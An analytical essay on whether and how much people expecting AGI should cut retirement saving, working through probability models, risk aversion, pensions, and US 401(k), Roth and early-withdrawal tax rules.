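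The researcher gave several reasons for doubt. Most goods may become so cheap that people run out of time to enjoy them before they run out of money. Political pressure may lead governments to restrict private ownership of whatever stays scarce, such as Old Master paintings, and the researcher expected them to forbid private ownership of galaxies too. The commenter's scenario also requires a few people to be powerful enough to shut billions of others out of the future for good, yet not powerful enough to take what small investors own. Even if the scenario did come about, the researcher doubted that starting with $300,000 rather than $100,000 would make any measurable difference.

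That last objection is convincing about galaxies, but less so about retirement. A fortune of $1.12 million is tiny next to a multibillionaire's, but a retiree mainly needs it to cover rent, food and care. Cheaper goods would reduce the savings a person needs and greatly help someone with a little money, but someone with no money still couldn't buy them. Another commenter pointed out that land will stay scarce even if everything else gets cheaper, so rents may remain high.

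Expropriation is a harder objection to answer. Shares are worth something only while the law protects their owners, and a government or company with control of very powerful AI might not need to respect small investors' property rights. The 35-year-old could save, correctly foresee that capital would matter, and still lose everything. This counts as an outcome where savings don't matter, so anyone who thinks it likely should use a lower q.

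The case for saving to own a larger share of the galaxies also depends on how much the saver would enjoy the extra wealth. If risk aversion (γ) is 1, a 10% increase in wealth adds the same amount to a person's well-being however rich they already are. If γ is 2, the same percentage increase adds only a thousandth as much for someone who is a thousand times richer. People who save in the hope of such vast wealth are therefore assuming an unusually strong appetite for more.

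### Working out q

The 35-year-old sees a 70% chance of AGI before they turn 65. If it arrives, they think extinction is 30% likely and shared plenty 35% likely. The remaining 35% covers futures where their savings still matter, either because owners of capital keep most of the gains or because a long disruption has not ended. Adding the 30% chance that AGI doesn't come in time gives

q = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.545

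or about 0.55. So even though this person thinks AGI will probably arrive before they retire, savings are slightly more likely than not to matter. The calculation leaves out the ordinary risk of dying before 65, which every retirement plan faces.

More generally, if p is the chance of AGI before retirement and m is the chance that savings still matter if that happens, then the chance that savings will matter is q = (1 − p) + p × m. The table shows q for several values of p and m.

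| Chance of AGI before 65 (p) | m = 10% | m = 35% | m = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

In the example, raising the chance of AGI by 10 percentage points lowers q by 0.065. Moving 10 points from extinction or shared plenty to the futures where savings matter raises q by 0.07. With the expert panel's 48% chance of AGI by 2056 and everything else unchanged, q would be about 0.69.

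The 35% is the least well supported number here. Barnett's 1 in 3 is about wages, and a person's wages can collapse while generous public payments make their savings unimportant. The Metaculus forecast of employment has the same limitation. Someone who trusts democratic governments to tax those who gain most from AGI might choose 10%, and someone who doesn't might choose 60%. In the example, going from 10% to 60% raises q from 0.37 to 0.72, which is a bigger change than moving the chance of AGI between 50% and 90% makes.

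Moving probability between extinction and shared plenty doesn't change q, so a person who becomes less afraid of extinction shouldn't necessarily save more. If the 35-year-old cut their 30% for extinction to Metaculus's 1% and moved the difference to shared plenty, q would stay at 0.55. If they split the difference equally between shared plenty and the futures where savings matter, q would rise to about 0.65.

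The chance that savings will matter, q, is at least the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before the saver retires. The simple argument for stopping requires q to be under 0.10, so the saver has to be more than 90% sure that AGI will arrive by then and almost sure that savings won't matter once it does. Many people with short timelines may be that sure of AGI by 2056, but it doesn't follow that savings won't matter afterwards.

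The date of AGI also affects m. If AGI arrives in 2030, the world will have had 26 years to settle into abundance or disaster before the 35-year-old retires. If it arrives in 2054, they will retire during the upheaval and will probably need their own money. The 35% in the example could be an average over early and late arrival. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2056, and the chance that savings still matter is 25% in the first case and 60% in the second. Then q is 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.12, or 0.545 again. If the whole 70% fell before 2040, q would drop to 0.475.

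A 60-year-old who accepts Metaculus's median and retires in 2031 has about an even chance of retiring before AGI. If AGI comes first, it will still be recent when they retire, so savings will very likely still matter, at least for some years. If that likelihood is 80%, q is 0.90, even though this forecast puts AGI sooner than the one in the example.

### Which futures to plan for

Kaufman took a different approach in *Personal AI Planning* (November 2024). He expected that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years, and he took this into account in his work on detecting pathogens but mostly ignored it in his personal life. He booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, saved for retirement and prepared his children for a world like that of the recent past. He reasoned that very capable AI would probably make everyone either rich or dead, in which case his personal choices would hardly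 matter. They would matter most if AI turned out to be no more transformative than the internet, so he planned mainly for that future. He was more wary of locking money up, though, and wondered whether he should have kept the money he had spent on solar panels.

The 2015 LessWrong commenter reasoned similarly but prepared for the unequal future instead. Which future should weigh more depends on the forecast. In the worked example, 0.30 of q comes from AGI not arriving in time and 0.245 from AGI arriving and savings still mattering, so Kaufman's future accounts for slightly more than half of q. If the 35-year-old instead puts the chance of AGI before age 65 at 90%, the two parts are 0.10 and 0.315, and about three-quarters of q comes from futures in which AGI arrives.

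Kaufman's argument therefore works best for people who think AGI may well take decades. Those who are confident that it will come soon have more reason to rely on the older hedging argument and to consider whether their investments would hold their value in an unequal world. A plan that suits an ordinary retirement might serve them badly. The 35-year-old in the example has to prepare for both futures and still faces a 45% chance that the money will make no noticeable difference.

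## How much less to save

The easiest way to turn a forecast into a savings amount is to multiply normal saving by the probability that transformative AI won't arrive before retirement. Denkenberger suggests this in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* The 35-year-old in the example puts that probability at 30%, so they would cut their contribution from $13,000 a year to $3,900.

This leaves out futures in which transformative AI arrives and people still need savings. Denkenberger himself mentions some of these, such as governments paying no universal income or less than a person is satisfied with. Using q, the chance that savings matter, includes those futures. With q at 0.545, the rule gives about $7,100.

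Denkenberger offered the rule as a draft. He had started on a more complicated model, in which people want the same confidence of not running out of money as they would have in a normal world, but he thought people were more likely to use a simple rule. His first calculations suggested saving somewhat more than the rule implies. He also made exceptions for workers with a generous employer match and for those who expect AI to take their job soon, though he suspected that being able to change direction quickly would help the second group more than savings. Vasco Grilo recommended a financial life model by METR's Joel Becker, who has a background in academic economics. Denkenberger replied that it takes AGI into account and is "way better than my heuristic".

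### What the life-cycle model gives instead

Economists usually use the life-cycle model to work out how much consumption smoothing is best. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) added the risk of dying early. In Yaari's model, a person multiplies the value of spending at each future age by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. That chance can be the person's own estimate rather than a figure from a mortality table. *Subjective survival beliefs and the life-cycle model* (Jeong, Owadally and colleagues) uses an American household survey to estimate how long people think they will live, because these beliefs differ from actuarial data and affect how much people save.

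For someone who expects AGI, q can take the place of the survival probability.

Suppose life has two equal parts, work and retirement. Savings earn no interest, and the retiree has no other income. The worker earns 1, saves s and spends 1 − s. With risk aversion γ, an extra dollar spent now is worth (1 − s)<sup>−γ</sup>. An extra dollar saved is worth s<sup>−γ</sup> in the futures where savings matter, and so q × s<sup>−γ</sup> on average. If one of these were larger than the other, the worker could do better by moving a dollar, so at the best level of saving they are equal:

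(1 − s)<sup>−γ</sup> = q × s<sup>−γ</sup>, or s / (1 − s) = q<sup>1/γ</sup>

A worker who is sure that savings will matter has q = 1 and saves half their income. If q is 0.5, they save 67% of that amount when γ is 1 and 88% when γ is 3. If q is 0.2, the figures are 33% and 74%.

Saving falls by less than Denkenberger's rule implies because each dollar cut from savings makes the remaining ones more valuable. If q = 0.5 and γ = 1, the rule has the worker cut saving from 0.5 to 0.25 of their income and spend 0.75 now. An extra dollar is then worth 1/0.75, or 1.33, if spent now, and 1/0.25, or 4, in retirement, which is 2 when weighted by q. The worker has therefore cut too far. The two values are equal when they save a third of their income. With γ = 3, the same cut would leave a saved dollar worth 13.5 times as much as a spent one.

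The answer therefore depends heavily on γ, and few people know their own. A person can roughly estimate it by imagining a coin toss that doubles their spending for life on heads and cuts it for life on tails, then deciding the largest cut they would accept. That would be a half for someone with a γ of 1, a third for a γ of 2, and about a quarter for a γ of 3.

Life-cycle models have a poor record as a source of advice. *The Life Cycle Model Is (Almost) Ready for Prime Time* points out that most of them imply retirees should spend almost all their wealth and then live from one pension payment to the next, and that a financial adviser who recommended this would probably be fired. When the Federal Reserve asks retired Americans their most important reason for saving, the most common answer is "Liquidity / The Future". The paper therefore proposes a model in which people value owning wealth in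 itself. People who do would benefit from their savings in every year before AGI arrives, whatever happens afterwards, so they would save too little if they followed the simple formula.

### When to stop altogether

In the formula above, nobody stops saving unless q is zero, because a retiree without savings would have nothing at all. Most people will have some other income. Suppose a state pension pays a fraction b of what the worker earned, and each saved dollar grows to R dollars by retirement. Someone who saves nothing spends 1 now and b later. Their first saved dollar costs them 1 in value today and brings q × R × b<sup>−γ</sup> on average. Saving nothing is right only if the benefit is no greater than the cost, which means that

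q ≤ b<sup>γ</sup> / R

With b at 0.4 and R at 1, the worker should stop saving if q is at most 0.4 when γ is 1, 0.16 when γ is 2, and 0.064 when γ is 3. Setting R at 1 assumes that investments usually grow just enough to offset how much less most people care about the distant future, which is somewhat less. An employer match has the same effect as a higher R. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar saved, the thresholds fall by a third, to about 0.27, 0.11 and 0.04.

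A pension also changes how much a person should save if they keep saving. The table shows the best amount as a percentage of what the same worker would save if q were 1.

| Risk aversion (γ) | q = 0.5, no pension | q = 0.5, pension of 0.4 | q = 0.2, no pension | q = 0.2, pension of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 83% | 60% | 62% | 11% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 74% | 39% |

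The cuts are larger with a pension because the retiree doesn't rely on savings alone. Denkenberger's rule would give 50% and 20% here, which is too low for everyone without a pension and too high for someone with a pension and a γ of 1. His rule is a reasonable compromise for someone who has no idea what their γ is, though it can be much too high or much too low.

The 35-year-old's q of 0.545 is above all of these thresholds, so they shouldn't stop saving. The answer is less clear for someone who, like Soares, thinks humanity more likely than not has under a decade left. That belief puts q below about 0.5 but doesn't determine its exact value. Suppose a person sees a 60% chance of extinction within ten years and a further 20% chance before they retire, and thinks savings will matter in half of the futures that remain. Their q is 0.1. With b at 0.4, R at 1 and no match, they should stop if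 γ is 1 or 2 and continue if γ is 3, so two people with this forecast could reasonably make different choices.

According to *You can't really bet on doom*, a person who thinks doom is literally inevitable may as well go further and empty their pension, remortgage the house and enjoy the next five years. Stopping new contributions requires less certainty, but it does require either a low q or a fairly comfortable retirement without them.

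Existing savings can provide that comfort. Suppose a 35-year-old on the same salary already has $200,000 in a 401(k). At 5% a year, it will grow to about $864,000 by age 65, which would pay about $56,000 a year for thirty years if it kept earning 5%. Together with a pension of 40% of salary, that makes b about 0.83. The threshold for stopping rises to 0.83 when γ is 1, 0.69 when it is 2 and 0.58 when it is 3. Someone with a q of 0.545 could then give up unmatched contributions in all three cases, though only just when γ is 3. The well-known people who have stopped may be in this position. Kokotajlo has said that he has a lot of money, and the case for copying him depends on his wealth at least as much as on his forecast.

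Dylan Richardson, commenting on Denkenberger's post, gave a different reason for saving less. He argued that if a person is only a chain of connected mental states, saving for a distant retirement is rather like saving for someone else's. Someone who accepts this will value later spending less, which raises the threshold for stopping. But the argument has nothing to do with AGI, and a person who believes it should already have been saving less than standard advice recommends.

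### Whether a big change needs extreme confidence

In a 2024 LessWrong discussion of retirement accounts, one commenter argued that only very confident optimism or pessimism about AI could justify a major change in how much people spend. The commenter thought that anyone who sees a significant chance of an ordinary future should save almost as much as they would have without knowing about AI. The commenter linked to a calculation they had made in an earlier debate about whether fear of extinction should raise interest rates.

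That debate had produced a puzzle about a woman called Alice, who thinks there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. She can have $1 million today if she agrees to hand over a $1.5 million holiday home the day after tomorrow. In dollars, her expected profit is $250,000, because she gets $1 million for certain and has only an even chance of losing the house. But if she can't do anything enjoyable with $1 million in one day, the money is useless to her if the world ends. If it doesn't end, she is $500,000 worse off, so she has an expected loss of $250,000. The result depends on how much enjoyment a person can buy at short notice.

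In the linked calculation, Alice has more time, with $5 million to last fifty years and a plan to spend $100,000 a year. The commenter measured the value of each year's spending by its logarithm, which corresponds to γ = 1. Alice then learns that the world has a 50% chance of being destroyed in five years. Her original plan now scores 82.5. Spending $550,000 a year for five years and $50,000 a year after that lowers the score to 79.4. The best plan, $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year afterwards, scores 82.9. The commenter thought a gain of 0.4 too small to bother with, especially if Alice had to give up investment returns to get it.

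The arithmetic is correct, but the gain looks smaller than it is because the scale starts from zero at an income of $100 a year, so every plan scores highly. Measured in money, moving to the best plan is worth as much to Alice as spending 3% more every year of her life. Under that plan, she spends 82% more until the danger has passed, but the amount she sets aside for later falls by only 9%. It falls so little because five years is a short time in which to spend money, and each extra dollar is soon worth much less to her than the one before.

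This is why the commenter's Alice keeps back much more than the worker in the two-period model, who cuts saving by a third with the same q and γ. The worker can spread the extra spending over half a lifetime. Someone who expects AGI within five years and plans to reconsider if it doesn't come is more like Alice, and would gain less from stopping than the table suggests. They would also lose less, because they would miss only five years of contributions.

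The same commenter made another point about smoothing that applies to many people in the technology industry. Workers in their first highly paid job may be earning more than they ever will again. They might burn out, move to work they like better or have children to support, and pay for software engineers in the United States could fall towards what other professionals earn. These are all reasons to save a good deal, even without considering retirement.

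### The amount in the worked example

Suppose also that the 35-year-old works for thirty years, is retired for thirty, and earns 5% on their investments throughout. Social Security pays them $52,000 a year, or 40% of salary. That is probably generous, because Social Security replaces a smaller share of a high salary than of a low one. Ignoring tax, contributing $13,000 a year leaves them $117,000 to spend each year while they work and gives them about $125,000 a year in retirement, of which $73,000 comes from savings. Suppose $13,000 a year would be the right amount to save if q were 1.

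Each dollar they contribute every year adds $4.32 to their yearly income in retirement, or $6.48 if their employer adds 50 cents to each dollar. If q is 0.545, the best yearly contribution is $7,800 when γ is 1 or 2, and about $8,600 when γ is 3.

The first of these figures is the limit of the employer match. Matched dollars are worth saving even at a γ of 1, but unmatched dollars are worth saving only if γ is well above 2. The result doesn't depend much on the size of the Social Security benefit. If the benefit were $39,000 instead, the best contribution would still be $7,800 at the two lower values of γ and would rise to about $9,000 at the highest.

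On this forecast, the 35-year-old should cut their contribution by about 40% and keep the whole match. Denkenberger's rule with q included gave a similar figure, $7,100. It ignores the match, the pension and the saver's temperament, but their effects happen to offset one another here. They would not offset at q = 0.2, where the rule gives $2,600 and the model gives nothing at γ = 1, about $3,400 at γ = 2 and about $5,700 at γ = 3.

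### If people will be richer

People who expect a boom have another reason to spend now, since they would be saving for a time when they are richer. In the discussion of retirement accounts, a second commenter objected that the calculation about Alice left out a boom and considered only destruction and normality. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking a trip to Italy now, partly for the same reason.

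The first commenter replied that the calculation is the same whether money stops mattering for happy or unhappy reasons. That is right if money really does stop mattering. The formulas above already give a saved dollar no value in a future of shared plenty, so a reader who has used q would be double-counting that future if they cut their saving again because of growth.

They may even have cut too much, because the true value of an extra dollar under shared plenty isn't quite zero. In the earlier example, a retiree gets $1 million a year in public payments and $73,000 from savings. An extra dollar is then worth about 12% as much as in an ordinary retirement on $125,000 if γ is 1, and about 1% as much if γ is 2. Since the 35-year-old gives shared plenty a 24.5% chance, counting this would raise their effective q by only about 0.03 at γ = 1 and hardly at all at γ = 2.

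The boom might also make savings grow much faster. If a saved dollar becomes R dollars while the saver's spending from other sources becomes G times as large, the saved dollar is worth about R/G<sup>γ</sup> as much as one spent today. To make up for a tenfold rise in spending, investments have to grow tenfold if γ is 1 and a hundredfold if γ is 2. Suppose the 35-year-old's savings pay ten times as much in the future of shared plenty, or $730,000 a year. An extra dollar contributed today is then worth 72% of what it would be in an ordinary retirement if γ is 1, and 5% if γ is 2.

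A boom that multiplies investments weakens the case for stopping among people with γ near 1, for whom that case looked strongest. They have the highest threshold because they don't mind very much if they are poorer later, but they also keep finding uses for money as they get richer, so the boom gives them a reason to save. People with γ at 3 can ignore the boom, but they badly need their savings in the other futures.

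If investments grew a thousandfold by 2040 while the saver's other spending grew tenfold, saving would be better than spending at γ = 2 and about as good at γ = 3. In the comments on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, the AI researcher who wrote it doubted that most people in their thirties or younger can buy an investment with an expected return that high. This doubt seems reasonable, because ordinary share funds hold many companies that AI may ruin as well as some that it will enrich.

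If prices fall, each saved dollar buys more, so it becomes more useful unless its owner already has enough. Advocates of spending sometimes argue as if falling prices made savings useless. One example is *Rational retirement plans*, a 2023 LessWrong post that advised against planning more than 20 years ahead. This argument works only if people run out of things they want, which is why the post relies on the claim that happiness stops rising above a certain income.

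New products make that less likely. Nobody in 1900 could buy antibiotics or air travel, and AI may also produce new things that people would pay a great deal for. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thought that the value of an extra dollar has still fallen as people have become richer, but that new goods have slowed the fall considerably. If that continues, the best γ for a very rich future is lower than the one that describes how people feel about ordinary gains and losses.

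A boom would also have to be enormous before savings stopped mattering. The most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, has GDP 32% higher by 2030, far more than most economists have estimated. If a person's spending rose by the same 32%, an extra dollar would be worth 24% less to them with γ at 1 and 57% less with γ at 3. This is a reason to save somewhat less, but a retiree in that economy would still want a pension.

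### If people will be poorer

*How to Die Optimally* (2026) models someone whose wages AI is taking away. Three friends, two of them economists, wrote the interactive paper as a challenge and left most of the execution to AI models. The person's pay shrinks exponentially, and how much they spend and save determines how long they can afford subsistence. Someone who plans ahead lives much longer, and better, than someone who spends each pay cheque as it comes. Above a certain return on capital, someone who plans ahead can survive indefinitely.

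As a rough calculation, suppose the 35-year-old's salary of $130,000 falls by 10% every year, and they need at least $40,000 a year to live on. If they spend everything they earn, they will have less than $40,000 a year to live on within 12 years. If they instead live on $40,000 from the start and invest the rest, they can do so indefinitely, but only if their investments return more than about 4.4% a year, ignoring tax.

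The model leaves out state support, extinction and the possibility that wages recover, so its advice applies only if the collapse is certain. Most people should instead assign the collapse a probability. In the worked example, 0.245 of q comes from futures in which AGI has arrived and savings still matter. So far the calculation has assumed that Social Security would pay as much in those futures as in an ordinary one, but the program would lose much of its funding if wages collapsed. If it paid the 35-year-old $13,000 a year in those futures instead of $52,000, their best contribution would still be $7,800 with γ at 1, but would rise to about $11,200 with γ at 2 and about $13,300 with γ at 3.

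The three results differ because people with a high γ care most about the worst future in which they are still alive. A cautious person who accepts this forecast should therefore save slightly more than if AGI were never coming, despite a 45% chance that the money will make no difference. This helps explain how Choudery and Thorstad could respond to AI by saving more while others stopped saving.

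Investments could do well in the same futures, which would reduce the amount a person needs to save. In the earlier example using Barnett's formula, capital earned about four times as much when wages collapsed. If the 35-year-old's savings also paid out four times as much, the best contribution would go back to $7,800 at all three values of γ. A person who expects wages to fall therefore has a much stronger case for extra saving if they also think ordinary shareholders will miss out on the gains.

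The strongest case for saving more comes from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, once transformative AI arrives, productivity grows by 30% a year and the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI. The parameter λ sets how much each household's share of that income depends on its wealth at that point. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and if λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets a share that is 10% larger.

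Households in the model have γ at 1 and the same forecast of transformative AI whatever the value of λ, which determines how the gains are divided. When λ is 0, they save less as soon as they come to expect transformative AI, as the growth argument suggests. For the first 5 to 12 years, they spend more than the economy produces by running down its capital. When λ is 1, they start by saving about 80% of what the economy produces.

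Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects that real people would respond much less. The model also leaves out the risk of extinction, which would reduce saving. Its households are all alike, so when they all save more, none gets ahead of the others, and each would be better off if they could agree not to compete. One critic replied that their savings would pay for data centres and bring transformative AI closer, which could benefit everyone. Maresca accepted that the model leaves out this link and thought both effects probably occur.

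The race gives a household reason to save more only if the extra savings would buy it a larger share. Maresca thinks λ could be well above 1, because the very rich may have the best chance of controlling AI. That would make competition at the top fiercer but leave less for small savers to win. If λ is 1, a household with a tenth of the average wealth gets a tenth of an average share, and doubling its wealth gets it a fifth. If λ is 2, it gets at most a hundredth, and doubling its wealth gets it at most a twenty-fifth. This race alone is therefore not a strong enough reason for the 35-year-old, who is starting from nothing, to contribute more than $13,000 a year.

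## Which account to use if the money may be needed early

The 35-year-old has cut their contribution to $7,800 a year. If they put that money in an ordinary investment account instead of the 401(k), they could sell whenever they liked and pay tax only on the profit. But they would give up $3,900 a year from their employer to avoid an early-withdrawal penalty of at most $1,170 on each year's contributions.

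### Getting at the money before 59½

Americans who have left an employer, including those who lost their job to AI, can usually withdraw their money from its 401(k) at any age if they pay the tax. Those who still work there often can't. According to the IRS's *401(k) resource guide*, a plan generally can't pay out a worker's own contributions until the worker leaves, turns 59½, becomes disabled or suffers financial hardship, though it can release matching contributions at any age its terms specify. So if the 35-year-old decides at 40 to spend the account on a year of travel, they will probably have to resign first.

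Plans may allow hardship withdrawals but don't have to, according to the IRS's *Retirement plans FAQs regarding hardship distributions*. The worker must have an immediate and heavy need for the money and no other reasonable way to pay. Medical bills, tuition, a funeral, the purchase of a main home and the threat of eviction normally qualify, while a boat or a television doesn't. A worker who qualifies can withdraw money despite the plan's usual ban, but usually still owes income tax and the 10% penalty.

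Many plans also let workers borrow up to half of their vested balance (the part they would keep if they left the job), to a maximum of $50,000. They normally have five years to repay the loan. After five years of the smaller contributions, the 35-year-old would have about $65,000 and could borrow about $32,000 without tax or penalty. But a worker who loses their job may have to repay the loan quickly or pay tax on it as a withdrawal.

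The IRS lists about two dozen exceptions to the 10% penalty. Savers can take up to $1,000 a year for a personal or family emergency. People who leave a job in or after the year they turn 55 can draw on that employer's 401(k) without penalty. Other exceptions apply only to an individual retirement account (IRA), which a person opens without an employer and can move money into from an old 401(k). These include college costs and up to $10,000 towards a first home. Many state and local government employees have a 457(b) account, and most withdrawals from it are exempt from the penalty.

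Savers of any age can also avoid the penalty by taking a series of roughly equal yearly payments, but these are small and hard to stop. The IRS's *Substantially equal periodic payments* gives the example of Bob, who starts at 50 with $400,000 in an IRA. He can take about $11,000 to $22,000 a year, depending on the method. He must continue for five years or until he is 59½, whichever is later. If he takes the wrong amount in any year, he owes the 10% penalty on everything he has withdrawn early, plus interest.

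If the 35-year-old leaves work at 45, when the account holds about $147,000, they could take about $8,500 a year using an interest rate of 5%, which the IRS always accepts. If the account earned 5%, it would still hold about $133,000 after ten years of payments. Such slow withdrawals are of little use to someone who expects the world to end within those ten years. The LessWrong commenter lexande, who worked out Alice's best spending plan, thinks equal payments are rarely a good idea because they are so inflexible.

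Converting to a Roth account is usually more useful. After leaving a job, a saver can move pre-tax money into a Roth IRA, pay income tax on the amount moved, and withdraw that amount five years later without penalty. The tax is low if they have little other income. Someone with no other income in 2026 could convert $16,100 tax-free because the standard deduction covers it. Converting some each year would give them money to withdraw every year after the first five. But five years is a long wait for someone who expects AGI in ten. In a comment on his own post, Kaufman asked how likely people were to have five years' warning before they wanted to spend the money.

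Money contributed directly to a Roth IRA is the easiest to reach. The saver can withdraw those contributions at any time without tax or penalty and has to wait only for the gains. Newsroom America's *IRS Raises 401(k) Contribution Limit to $25,500 for 2027* (2026) reports that the IRA contribution limit for 2027 is $7,500 and starts to fall at an income of $158,000. The 35-year-old earns less than that, so they could contribute the full amount on top of what they put in the 401(k).

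### The dispute over Roth accounts

In his February 2024 post, Kaufman compared an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k). He noted that a saver can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and then withdraw the contributions, though some employers allow the transfer only after the saver has left. He added that capital gains tax applies to all growth in dollars, even growth that only matches inflation. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation of 2.5%, a 15% tax takes about 20% of the real gain over ten years. A Roth account avoids that tax if the saver waits until age 59½ to withdraw the gains.

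Kaufman's other main argument was that retirement accounts protect money from creditors and means tests. He put the amount that is safe in bankruptcy at about $1.5 million, but that kind of cap applies to IRAs, and a 401(k) normally has none. A 401(k) is also safe from someone who wins a lawsuit against the saver. Means tests for public support and college aid generally ignore retirement accounts but count ordinary ones. This could matter a good deal to someone who loses their work to AI, because the same savings in an ordinary account might disqualify them from help. Kaufman expected future rules to favor retirement accounts too, but that is a guess about politics. A government that had lost much of its payroll tax might turn to those accounts as an easy source of revenue.

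Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, replied that Kaufman's post was "catastrophically wrong" for people who expect AI soon, because it used a Roth account as its example instead of a pre-tax one. Kaufman had written that, five years after opening the account, savers have ways to take gains out tax-free before 59½, such as equal payments. Shulman answered that they mostly don't. Equal payments remove the penalty, but the saver still owes income tax on the gains, usually at a higher rate than capital gains tax.

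The IRS confirms Shulman's claim that Roth gains are taxable if withdrawn before age 59½. A Roth saver who withdraws gains early can therefore end up worse off than someone who never used a retirement account.

Kaufman responded with a comparison meant to be unfavourable to Roth accounts. Three people each save $100,000 of salary, and their investments double. The first used a pre-tax account and now converts it to a Roth IRA. The second used a Roth account from the start, and the third used an ordinary taxable account. After five more years and another 30% of growth, each withdraws enough to have $152,000 in hand. They pay 24% tax on income and 15% on capital gains. The table shows how much each has left, first by Kaufman's arithmetic and then with two mistakes corrected.

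| Account | Left over, Kaufman | Left over, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax, then converted | $46,000 | $36,000 |
| Roth | $7,000 | $6,000 |
| Ordinary | $19,000 | $30,000 |

Kaufman applied the 15% tax to everything the owner of the ordinary account sold, but it is owed only on the profit. He also had the first saver pay the $48,000 of conversion tax from the account being converted. Before 59½, money that leaves a pre-tax account without reaching another retirement account normally incurs the 10% penalty, which would leave the first saver with less to convert. With both corrections, the order of the three accounts stays the same, but the ordinary account is $24,000 ahead of the Roth instead of $12,000. Kaufman had called the difference between them relatively small.

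Shulman suggested paying the conversion tax from other savings, which avoids the penalty. The first saver would then have about $41,000 left, after allowing for what those other savings would have earned.

He also thought Kaufman's growth and tax rates were too low for someone who believes in short timelines. Such a person should probably own AI shares, he argued, unless they object on principle. Nvidia had risen twentyfold in five years, and he expected AI investments to grow more than tenfold again before a singularity. Almost all the money in a Roth account holding them would be gains. At the top US rates, the owner would lose 47% of those gains on an early withdrawal (37% income tax and the 10% penalty), compared with 23.8% in an ordinary account. After taxes and the penalty, each dollar outside the Roth would be worth 44% more than a dollar inside.

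The ordinary account's lead has an upper limit of 44%, which it approaches only when nearly the whole balance is gains. If the investments have doubled, the lead is 15%. Few people would pay the 37% tax rate on an early withdrawal, because it starts at about $640,000 of taxable income. At the 35-year-old's rates, the lead is at most 29%.

Whether to accept that risk depends on how likely the saver is to want the gains early. At the 35-year-old's rates, each dollar of gains in a Roth account costs 19 cents more in tax than in an ordinary account if they withdraw it early, and 15 cents less if they wait until 59½. The Roth is better on average if the chance of an early withdrawal is below 44%. This assumes the money grows equally in both cases, which Shulman would dispute. Suppose money withdrawn early has grown tenfold because AI took off, while money left until 59½ has only tripled because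 it didn't. The Roth is then better on average only if the chance of an early withdrawal is below about 15%.

lexande thought the danger was exaggerated for a different reason. If an account has grown tenfold, its owner needs only a small part of it for living expenses and can leave the rest to grow. This seems right for most people, but another commenter pointed out that some might want to spend it all on altruistic projects before AGI arrives. One person in the discussion, who worked at OpenAI, expected to want their savings within about three years and planned to donate large parts of them.

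lexande also said that a saver would pay income tax and the penalty on an early withdrawal from either kind of retirement account. That is true of the gains, but the pre-tax saver had tax relief at the start and so had more money invested. At a 24% rate, a penalised withdrawal from a pre-tax account gives more than one from a Roth account once the investments have grown by about 63%. Before that, the Roth is better because so much of the balance is contributions.

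When Shulman wrote, he was 41 and 18 years away from being able to withdraw his Roth gains tax-free. He treated his Roth balances as insurance in case AI progress collapsed, and preferred to put new contributions in a pre-tax account. He added that pre-tax accounts suit most people better, because they can withdraw or convert the money in low-income years. lexande agreed but thought Kaufman's main point still held, because retirement accounts can be worthwhile even for people with fairly short timelines, and these calculations support both points.

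*To Roth or Not to Roth?* (Camp, Kuselias and Manley, 2025) argues more generally that popular advice in favour of Roth accounts undervalues putting off tax for decades. But it compares two retirees who save the same amount, which leaves the pre-tax saver with more take-home pay during their working years. If both gave up the same take-home pay and paid 24% tax now and in retirement, a dollar of salary saved at 35 would become $3.28 after tax at 65 in either account. The pre-tax account is better for people who will pay a lower rate in retirement, as many do. A Roth account is better if rates rise, which could happen if AI puts many people out of work and governments tax owners of capital to support them.

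### Whether tax-free growth makes up for the penalty

Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that it doesn't take many years for the compounded tax advantages of a retirement account to exceed the early withdrawal penalty. If he is right, people with short timelines have little reason to worry about locking up their money, even without an employer match.

To test this, take a dollar of salary that grows by a factor G before the saver withdraws it. In a pre-tax account the whole dollar grows, and the saver then loses 24% to income tax and 10% to the penalty, which leaves 0.66G. In an ordinary account the saver first pays 24% tax and invests 76 cents, then pays 15% on the gain, which leaves

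0.76 × (1 + 0.85 × (G − 1)) = 0.114 + 0.646G

Setting the two equal gives G = 0.114 / 0.014, or about 8.1, so the pre-tax account overtakes the ordinary one only after the investments have grown about eightfold. At 7.6% a year (a 5% real return with 2.5% inflation), that takes 29 years, by which time the 35-year-old would be over 59½ and owe no penalty.

| Growth (G) | Pre-tax, withdrawn at 24% tax plus penalty | Ordinary account | Pre-tax, withdrawn at 12% tax plus penalty |
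|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.66 | $0.76 | $0.78 |
| 2 | $1.32 | $1.41 | $1.56 |
| 4 | $2.64 | $2.70 | $3.12 |
| 8 | $5.28 | $5.28 | $6.24 |

The ordinary account does somewhat worse in practice, because its owner pays tax on dividends every year, leaving less to reinvest. If dividends make up 2 percentage points of the yearly return, the pre-tax account catches up after about 19 years, when the investments have roughly quadrupled. That is still far too slow for someone who expects to need the money within ten years. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore wrong if the tax rate stays the same, though after the first few years the gap is only a few per cent.

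The claim is much stronger if the saver withdraws the money in a year of low income. Someone who got tax relief at 24% and pays 12% income tax on the withdrawal keeps 0.78G after the penalty. That is more than the ordinary account would give, even on the first day and even if its gains are never taxed. With that relief, the pre-tax account is ahead immediately whenever the average income tax rate on the withdrawal is below 14%. At 2026 rates, a single person with no other income can withdraw about $110,000 in a year before the average rate reaches 14%.

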